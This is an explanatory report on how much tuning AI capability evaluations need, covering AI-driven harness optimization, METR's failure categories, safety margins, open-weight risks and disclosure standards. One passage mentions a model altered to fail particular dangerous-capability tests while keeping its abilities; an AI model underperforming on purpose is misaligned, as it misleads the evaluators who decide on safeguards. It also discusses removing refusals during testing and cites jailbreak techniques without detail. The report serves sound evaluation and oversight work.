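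### Letting an AI system do the tuning

An evaluator could have an AI agent, rather than engineers, improve the harness for every model, with the same instructions and budget each time. Such tools can already improve strong systems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that one raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They warn that a better harness doesn't settle how much of a score to credit to the model, and that some developers of these tools make that harder to judge by reporting results only in their own harness.

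*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the result depends on which AI system does the tuning. The system doing the tuning, called the optimizer, is a language model working in a coding harness. It tries to improve a simple starting harness for another model, called the target. On one set of tasks, the optimizer can see the result and full record of each attempt, and on a second set it sees only the overall score. It can run each set up to four times in full, within a limit on the target's tokens. The optimizer then nominates one harness, which the researchers score on a third set of tasks that the optimizer has never seen.

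They report how much of the possible improvement each optimizer achieved:

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On OfficeQA, which asks questions about documents, the starting harness scored 34.1%. An optimizer with g = 0.63 closed 63% of the gap between that and a perfect score, reaching about 75.6% (34.1 + 0.63 × 65.9). The next table converts the other OfficeQA results the same way. The target model, starting harness and testing budget were the same in every case.

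| Optimizer model | Final score, working in OpenCode (%) | Final score, working in its native harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.3 | 38.7 |

The same target model scored from 39% to 76%, depending on which AI system had tuned its harness. Across the benchmark's four tasks, changing the optimizer's model changed g by 0.142 on average, while changing the harness the optimizer worked in changed it by 0.079. Native harnesses had no consistent advantage over OpenCode, scoring higher in 9 of 20 comparisons.

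These figures are averages of two runs, which sometimes differed greatly. Kimi K3's two runs in OpenCode had gains of 0.23 and 0.59, equivalent to final scores of about 49% and 73%. An evaluator who tuned two equally good target models once each could therefore find a large gap between them just because one tuning run went better. Repeating the whole tuning process several times for each model would reduce this error but multiply the cost.

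In most runs, the nominated harness scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best score the optimizer had seen on the second set. The optimizer may have chosen a harness whose earlier score was inflated by luck, which a fresh test is meant to catch, or the hidden tasks may have been harder. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

An equal budget also equalizes only the resources it covers. The typical optimizer made only 8 test requests, 4% of the number allowed, but used 82% of its allowed task runs, so the limit on task runs was the one that mattered. The researchers didn't limit how much the optimizers themselves could reason, so a company with more computing power could get better tuning within the same official budget.

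Newer optimizers can be much better than older ones. With five successive GPT models as the optimizer, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. If an evaluator tunes one model's harness with this year's optimizer and compares its score with that of an older model tuned with last year's, progress in the optimizer will look like progress in the model. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would have to retune the older model's harness with the new optimizer.

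HarnessOpt-Bench used only one target model for each task, so it can't show whether an optimizer works better for some target models than for others. For example, a Claude optimizer might write prompts that suit Claude models especially well. Evaluators could check for this by tuning every target model with optimizers from at least two companies and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

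## How much tuning should a test for dangerous capabilities use?

If a test for dangerous capabilities uses too little tuning, a developer may release a model that helps someone build a weapon. That is a worse outcome than a buyer choosing the weaker coding assistant because a product comparison used uneven tuning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing such capabilities, concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

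Because a missed danger costs so much, a small remaining doubt matters. Suppose a developer has finished testing and thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has a dangerous ability the tests missed. Leaving out safeguards costs L if the ability exists, and adding them costs C if it doesn't. Adding them is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If missing a danger and adding needless safeguards are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards only when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 50%. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad, the developer should add them once that probability passes about 2%. A test that leaves a 5% chance of error would satisfy most buyers of coding assistants, but it wouldn't justify releasing this model without safeguards.

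The test only needs to show what a realistic user, attacker or thief could get the model to do. A customer can change the prompts and tools, while a thief who copies the weights can also fine-tune the model. METR adds that a developer could alter a model so that it fails particular tests but keeps most of its abilities. Evaluators make this cheating harder when they try to improve the model's performance.

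### METR's three kinds of failure

In 2024 METR published guidelines for deciding how much tuning is enough. It wanted a score that reflected what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all that work first. It proposed that evaluators tune the model a little, look at why it still failed, and judge which failures would be easy to remove. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the process within a month.

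Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Its harness must at least let it reason before acting, run commands and see the output, and keep working when its history is too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or harness exist, evaluators use the one that scores highest. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics such as following instructions needs more work before the test can start.

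The evaluators then run the agent on the development set and sort its failures into three kinds. One kind, the spurious failure, has a small, general fix. For example, an agent might ask a user to confirm its plan and then wait, although nobody is there to answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells it to proceed alone would fix this on almost any task. Ethical refusals also count as spurious failures, since a little fine-tuning is likely to remove them.

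A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, an agent might misunderstand a difficult point about how a program manages memory and base the rest of its work on that mistake. Evaluators can try better tools or more training, but they don't know in advance whether either will help.

The remaining kind is a tradeoff, where a fix for one task may make performance on others worse. Suppose an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would let it finish this task, but might cause more mistakes on tasks where checking is worthwhile. METR also puts some apparent bugs in this group. If a browsing tool can't display a particular website, adding code just for that site would help only with that task.

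These categories can be hard to tell apart. METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistakes all go in the same direction. An agent that always gives up too early can learn a simple correction. If an agent overestimates the tokens needed for some approaches and underestimates them for others, no simple correction exists, and METR counts the failure as real.

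Evaluators treat each kind differently:

| Kind of failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | Try to fix the most important ones | Leave as failures |
| Tradeoff | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch this kind | Leave as failures, unless the evaluator had decided to patch this kind |

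The evaluators stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and all major types of other failures. They may also stop after addressing the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 40 test runs, a raw score of 45%. Of its 22 failures, 6 are spurious, 9 are real and 7 are tradeoffs. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 60%. If the evaluators instead fix those six runs and repeat them, perhaps only four succeed, which gives 55%. If they also decide to patch tradeoffs, and count both kinds of failure as successes, the score is 77.5%. METR's rules allow all of these scores except the raw 45%. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 70%, whether the agent reached it would depend on how the evaluators handled tradeoffs.

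METR describes several checks on the process. A development score far above the test score suggests overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, evaluators should also test an agent fitted less closely to the development tasks. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess can score well.

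The guidelines deliberately make it harder to lower a score than to raise one. Evaluators may choose which runs to repeat, but not in a way that lowers the total. They also need specific evidence to discard a high score as memorized, such as long passages copied from a published solution; worse results on similar tasks are not enough. These rules suit a test in which underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

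METR called its recommendations informed guesses. When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. The score will be too high if evaluators treat a real failure as spurious, and too low if they overlook a limitation that is easy to fix. The method is also labor-intensive, because someone has to read every test run that fell short of the best possible result.

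### METR's short access to o1

Soon afterward, METR couldn't finish this kind of work on early versions of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It had about ten days to test them in 2024. METR reported that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but that it could not confidently give an upper bound on their capabilities.

Small changes to the harness had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR's staff also read the models' work and found that they seemed to reason and plan well. When a score jumps after a few days of tuning, there is good reason to expect more gains from another week, so the unremarkable final score was not very reassuring.

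METR classed roughly 70% of the failures it observed in its o1 tests as spurious. One of its researchers cautioned that this definition was broad, and estimated from earlier models that a small amount of work would fix about half of such failures. If both figures applied, that work would fix about 35% of all failures. An agent that had failed 60% of its runs could then improve its score from 40% to as much as 61%.

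The American and British governments' AI testing institutes were also cautious about o1, describing their joint results as preliminary and as a partial assessment of the model at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

A longer testing period would have helped METR, but its length should depend on the model. If a new model works very differently from earlier ones, evaluators may spend most of a fixed period finding out how to test it. The results may therefore be least reliable for the models most likely to have new abilities.

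### Matching effort to attackers

OpenAI's 2025 framework bases the amount of elicitation on its threat models, which describe who might cause a particular harm and how. For each threat model, tests should approximate everything the adversary could extract from the AI model. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best harnesses available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights.

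OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that would indicate possible danger. If the results are unclear, OpenAI's internal safety advisers can request slower tests, such as having human experts try to misuse the model or running studies in biology laboratories. OpenAI considers any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and methods keep improving.

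This standard is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify how many weeks of staff time or how many tokens would meet it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also notes the lack of detail about the capability evaluations. So an outsider can't tell from the framework alone whether OpenAI worked as hard on a test as the attackers it has in mind would.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that before testing, evaluators describe the attacker and record how much elicitation that description requires. A test modeled on an organized group might then have several people divide the work and return to it over many sessions, since one person working for an afternoon would be a poor substitute. The paper warns that tests with trivial budgets may underestimate what well-funded attackers can do. Recording the plan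 in advance would stop a developer from deciding, after seeing a low score, that the effort behind it had been enough.

Other companies' frameworks vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria. The table gives percentage scores on three criteria for the seven companies that got any credit for justifying the claim that their elicitation matches what attackers could do.

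| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Accounts for later tuning | States how often it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Microsoft | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Google DeepMind | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Meta | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Amazon | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The other five companies, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere, scored zero on elicitation. OpenAI scored highest on elicitation but zero on specifying how often it would repeat its tests, which is a serious omission because the company expects its results to go out of date. Microsoft commits to retesting at least every six months, partly to check how much fine-tuning and new tools have improved a model.

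Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so a company could test more or less thoroughly than its score suggests. The grades also involved judgment, and companies revise the documents. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

These frameworks now matter legally. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague promise to do thorough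 elicitation would be hard to enforce.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. An obvious example would be a new harness that greatly raised the model's scores on dangerous tasks.

### Safety margins

A developer can allow for future improvements by adding a safety margin to the measured score. It treats the model as below the danger threshold only if

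measured score + margin < threshold

The margin should cover whatever better prompts, tools and training could add before the developer tests the model again. A developer that retests every six months needs to cover only six months of improvements, provided it can restrict the model promptly if a later result is worrying.

METR tried to estimate such gains by measuring how much its own elicitation had improved earlier agents. It used a separate set of tasks because it had developed its harness while looking at the main tasks. METR thought its estimate could be too high, because the separate tasks may have been unusually well suited to the best GPT-4 agents, or too low, because a team with access to the weights could probably have achieved more than METR did.

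A margin based on the largest past gain from tuning is more cautious than one based on the average. Suppose later tuning raised four earlier models' scores by 5, 8, 12 and 30 points, and a new model scores 30% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%. Adding the average gain, about 14 points, puts the new model at 44%, below the threshold, while adding the largest gain puts it at 60%. The average would have been too small for one of the four earlier models, which is a high failure rate when the harm could be catastrophic. Even the largest past gain may be too small if the new model responds to tuning in a new way, as o1 seemed to.

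METR asked evaluators to declare that their margin was sufficient and that they knew of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. It accepted that another team might still try 100 strategies and find one that produced large gains within a week. It recommended checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the projection with what the model eventually achieved. These checks would also provide better data for setting the next margin.

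OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its governance framework but gives no figures. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the 2025 framework, "Critical" is the highest danger level, and a model that reaches it requires safeguards even during development.

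On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had announced the possible danger 25 days before this conclusion.

When evaluators can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, it makes sense to take precautions against any danger they can't rule out. But this works only if they have tried hard enough to find signs of danger. A model tested with a poor harness may score so low that nobody suspects a problem, so the rule also needs a minimum standard for elicitation.

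### Models that anyone can fine-tune

Anyone can download the published weights of an open-weight model, remove its refusals, train it on new tasks and run it without the developer watching. A worst-case test before release therefore has to include these changes. Evaluators fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, give it suitable tools and compare the result with the danger threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, because tests for a hosted version may no longer be adequate.

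Even a test designed to measure a model's worst-case capabilities can underestimate them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks, points out that a government might have a private database of software flaws that evaluators lack. With these better training examples, the government could produce a more capable model than the evaluators did.

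Since a developer can't recall published weights, the safety margin also has to cover every improvement that anyone makes for as long as people use the model. Records of past gains can't establish how large those improvements will be. A developer could make the more modest claim that its model adds little to what attackers can already do with other open models, but to support that claim, it would need to tune those models equally hard.

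Outside evaluators often have much less time than such a test would need. METR spent about one workday on elicitation for each of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. This was less than it had spent on some earlier models, and METR acknowledged that other harnesses might work much better. It expected larger token budgets to make little difference to most of these models. But that doesn't show what a month of fine-tuning would have added, and people who download the weights can do that much fine-tuning.

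### Does maximal elicitation exaggerate the risk?

Few people will remove a model's refusals, build a special harness for it and spend weeks training it for an attack. A test that does all this can make a model look far more dangerous than it is in the hands of ordinary users. Overestimating the danger can lead developers to add safeguards that may block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers, and to delay useful products for people who would never misuse them.

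Ordinary use is a poor guide to rare disasters, though. If 100 million people use a model and one in a million has both the skill and the desire to do serious harm, there are 100 such people. Evaluators can infer almost nothing from the average user's behavior about what those 100 could achieve.

A capability score also isn't an estimate of risk. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI note that estimating the size and probability of a risk requires information their tests didn't cover. That includes how many people would attempt an attack and how often safeguards would stop them. OpenAI assesses capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, which lets it measure what a model could do if its refusals failed and then assess how likely they are to fail. Testing only the ordinary product would measure capabilities and safeguards together.

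The objection is stronger when a threshold refers to a particular kind of user. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices, people with only basic technical training. If a team of experts spends months getting useful answers from a model, the result may greatly overstate what a novice could get from it. For such a threshold, evaluators should test what novices achieve with the tools and instructions they could realistically find.

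Once an expert has fine-tuned an open-weight model and published the result, a novice only has to download it. For these models, a test that uses expert tuning can be a reasonable guide to what novices will soon be able to do. The gap between experts and novices is likely to last longer for a hosted model, because the developer can control fine-tuning and cut off people who misuse the model.

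## What should a report say about the tuning behind a result?

Readers can judge how close a score is to the most a model can do only if the evaluator describes both the setup and the work that went into finding it. Many published evaluations leave out much of the setup, and few mention the work that went into finding it.

### What evaluators leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often academic papers disclose their settings. They searched a large index of scholarly work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". The search returned 112,303 papers, of which 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task, often in medicine, law, coding or education. A language model read every abstract, along with the full text of the 4,766 papers that the researchers could get in a usable form.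 The full texts gave these results:

| Detail | Papers that disclose it (%) |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models that can reason | 21.2 |
| When the tests took place | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6 |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2 |

Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

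The full texts cover only about a quarter of the papers and overrepresent medicine and education, so the exact percentages may not hold for the rest. The audit also checked only whether a paper mentioned a setting, so a paper with a bad prompt could pass. It had no item on how many prompts or harnesses the researchers had tried.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the highest-ranked model in each paper trailed the best one available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The median lag was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The papers' lag grew by about 4 points a year.

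The size of this lag is uncertain because few papers say when they ran their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median lag to 14.8 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median lag was 3.5 points. The typical paper did test a model behind the frontier, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

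An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless stated their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may not realize that the researchers tested an older model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the tests, so they don't claim that a newer model or better setup would have reversed any particular result.

AI companies' own reports have had gaps too. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded how three reports from spring 2025 described tests of chemical and biological abilities. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The graders used STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). None of the reports gave full details of elicitation,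 although they were among the most detailed of the time. All three graders had helped write the checklist, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before publishing. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so newer reports may do better.

One of their examples shows why small details matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had said which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. But a reader who knew only that the scores were equal could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

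### What the proposed standards cover

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card", a list of settings in seven groups:

- execution: the computer environment, internet access, and limits on time and steps
- tools: which ones the model has and how errors appear to it
- context: how much text the model can see, and what the harness summarizes or retrieves
- scheduling: the agent's loop, its retries and its stopping rule
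- observability: the logs that the harness keeps
- verification: how the harness checks the model's work
- governance: permissions and points where a person must approve an action

The card for the fullest of their own harnesses lists 50 steps per task, 120 seconds per step, a context limit of 32,000 tokens and three attempts at a failed tool call. A reader comparing two such cards can see whether only one of the harnesses retried failed calls. But the minimum set of fields doesn't include the model's version, its reasoning setting, the total token budget or the cost.

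STREAM covers some of these. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to identify the exact model version and the active safeguards, and to describe the prompts, tools, harness and any fine-tuning. For full credit, developers must also report the token or time limits and the sampling settings, and explain how they designed the prompts. The checklist is for chemical and biological benchmarks, but little in these items is specific to those fields.

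A list of settings doesn't show how much each one affected the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends showing scores over a range of token budgets, as its own success curves do. Scores at high budgets are informative about well-funded groups, and scores at low budgets about people with little money. The paper also recommends that evaluators justify their rules on attempts and feedback by describing whose use of the model they aim to represent.

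ARC Prize already publishes something similar. For GPT-6 Astra, it gave the score and cost of twelve runs, covering six reasoning settings in each of two named harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. The maximum setting had the highest score, 62.7%, and the lowest cost. Reporting only the best score would have hidden this pattern.

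Publishing all the runs also lets readers check how much the choice of headline score matters. All six scores in the Provider Adapter harness were above 96%, so choosing the best of them made little difference. But ARC Prize gives no figures for the work that went into designing either harness.

METR asks evaluators to explain each failed run and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The declaration covers only methods that are already known and would predictably produce large gains.

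The declaration is useful because the people who tuned a model usually have the best sense of what they left undone. But a team that spent one afternoon on tuning could honestly make the same declaration, so its value depends on how hard the team looked for improvements.

| Proposal | Final setup | Search behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Detailed list of harness settings | Not covered |
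| *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* | Scores at many budgets; rules on attempts and feedback | Not covered |
| ARC Prize | Score and cost for each reasoning setting in two named harnesses | Not covered |
| METR | Reasons for each failed run; warning signs | Declaration that evaluators know of no easy large gain |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, limits and fine-tuning | How developers designed prompts; whether they reported their highest score |

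### The search behind the setup

Another team can rerun a test from a complete description of the final setup if it can get the same model and tasks, but the description doesn't show how the evaluators arrived at that setup. Two companies might publish identical Harness Cards and both report 65%, even though one tried a single setup and the other tried 50 on the same tasks and reported the best score. Luck tends to inflate the best of many scores, so the second company's result deserves less trust. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop people from choosing a harness to get the result they want.

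A report should state how many setups the evaluators tried and whether they measured the final score on tasks they hadn't used for tuning. The count should include every setup that received a score, even those the evaluators abandoned. Otherwise they could count 30 versions of a prompt as one setup.

Readers will interpret the number of attempts differently depending on the test. A company wants a high score on a product benchmark, so many attempts are a reason to suspect luck. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score may let the company release its model with fewer safeguards, so few attempts are a reason to suspect that the company didn't try very hard. One STREAM item addresses the second problem by asking developers to confirm whether they have reported the highest score they obtained under any conditions. A company that confirms this can't truthfully publish a reassuring 20%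 while leaving out a run that reached 45%.

**Staff time and computing cost** help readers judge who else could have done the same work. If two engineers reached a score in a week, many criminal groups could probably do it too. McCaslin and colleagues include staff time in a sample report for an invented company, where six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks. But in the elicitation items on their checklist, they mention time only for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A developer could therefore get full credit for describing its harness without saying whether the work took a day or a year.

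**Why the evaluators stopped tuning** affects how much more improvement a reader should expect. If they stopped because their last 20 ideas had failed, they have probably found most of the easy gains. If they stopped because their access to the model ended, many easy gains may remain. A list of failed attempts also helps readers judge this, because a specialist can use it to spot obvious ideas that nobody tried.

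Evaluators should also identify the data they used for tuning, so readers can check that none of it came from the test set. A report that compares several models should give all these details for each one.

### An example disclosure

The following disclosure and the two models in it are invented. It describes a software repair test in which the evaluators tuned each model separately.

| Disclosure | What a reader can infer |
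|---|---|
| Model A solved 128 of 200 test tasks (64%) and Model B solved 100 (50%), with one attempt per task. | Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap. A's true score in this setup is probably between 57% and 71%. |
| Each model ran in its own version of an open-source harness, with a command line, no web search and up to 20 million tokens per task. The code and settings are public. | Another team can rerun the test. The result doesn't cover use with web search. |
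| A's score was 48% at 1 million tokens and 58% at 5 million. | A was still improving, so a larger budget would probably help. |
| The evaluators tuned on 100 other tasks and ran the test set once. | Choosing a lucky setup during tuning did not inflate the final scores. |
| They tried 40 setups for A and 5 for B. A's best score during tuning was 71%. | A had more chances to find a good setup. Its fall from 71% to 64% may reflect luck, overfitting or harder test tasks. |
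| Tuning took 25 staff days and $16,000 in model costs for A, and 3 days and $2,000 for B. | Unequal tuning could explain some or all of A's lead. |
| Work on A stopped after ten setups in a row brought no gain. Work on B stopped when the time ran out. | This team had probably found most of its easy gains for A, but not for B. |
| A written plan and a second copy of the model as reviewer did not help A. Nobody tried fine-tuning. | Other teams can start with different ideas. The 64% is not an upper bound for people who can fine-tune A. |
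| The evaluators know of no easy way to raise A's score greatly. They expect clearer error messages to help B. | B's score may be well below what it could reach with a little more work. |
| An outside auditor read A's 72 failed runs and traced six of them to bugs. | Fixing those bugs alone could raise A's score to at most 67%. |

The first two rows are much weaker evidence that A is the better model once the reader knows that A received more than eight times as much staff time for tuning. If the evaluators saved every setup, they can improve the comparison with little extra work by testing the one they had reached for A after three days. They would need fresh tasks, since they have already seen how both models did on the test set.

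The disclosure also helps a company that has only three days to set up an agent. It shouldn't expect 64% from A unless it can reuse the published harness.

### Secrecy and misuse

Companies compete partly on their harnesses, so they have a commercial reason to keep the details private. A rival that read about a clever way to manage memory could soon copy it. But a company can publish the number of setups it tried and the staff time it spent without explaining how its harness works. These figures might show competitors how much it is investing, but that seems fairly minor compared with giving away the design.

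A more serious objection is that the details could be misused. A full account of how evaluators got a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions for doing it again, and a list of failed attempts would save an attacker time. Here too, a company can report how much effort it made without revealing its methods. The sample report by McCaslin and colleagues mentions 47 techniques for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It gives how long the invented company spent developing them but doesn't explain how any of them work.

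When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer have an independent body, such as a government AI institute, review them confidentially, and that the developer include that body's statement in its report. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for commercially valuable details, with the outside body confirming publicly that the elicitation followed good practice. They note that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organizations.

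Confidential review works only if the reviewer has enough time and access. METR had ten days with early versions of o1, which was too little time to put a confident upper bound on their capabilities. A reviewer who sees only the successful setups can't judge the search for them. A one-line statement that elicitation was adequate would be weak evidence, so the reviewer should also state which records it saw, how long it had, whether it ran its own tests and who paid for the work.

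Under METR's guidelines, reviewers read the transcripts of the test runs and check that every failure has an explanation. They also check that the evaluators either fixed the simple failures or counted those runs as successes, and that they had already tried to fix the most common harder failures during tuning.

### Cost and gaming

Basic disclosure takes little effort. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, with three core items: the exact model, the level of AI capability the paper's claims refer to, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would add about two sentences to most papers. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for companies, which often write their reports under severe time pressure.

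Keeping a record of the search takes little effort if the software saves each setup and its score automatically, but the record may be impossible to reconstruct months later. Reading failed runs takes much longer. An agent that fails 40% of 500 tasks leaves 200 transcripts, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 15 minutes each. That is reasonable before releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon. For an ordinary product comparison, a random sample of the failures would usually be enough.

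The hardest problem is that companies can game any standard that relies on their own records, for example by doing most of their tuning before the official count begins or leaving embarrassing runs out of the log. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about safety evidence supplied by the company selling the product. Staff time is especially easy to inflate, and even an accurate figure can mislead, since a specialist may achieve more in a week than newcomers do in two months.

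Evaluators can make some of this harder by registering a plan with an outside body before they start, including the stopping rule and the time they will spend on each model. STREAM gives credit for similarly registering in advance which results would lead to a more serious conclusion about risk. A company could still tune in secret before registering its plan.

METR proposes having another team try to beat the score, which depends much less on the company's honesty. If newcomers with the same model and tools achieve a large gain in a few days, the original evaluators missed something important, however many hours they reported. If the newcomers fail after several weeks of serious work, the declaration that no easy gain is known becomes much more credible.
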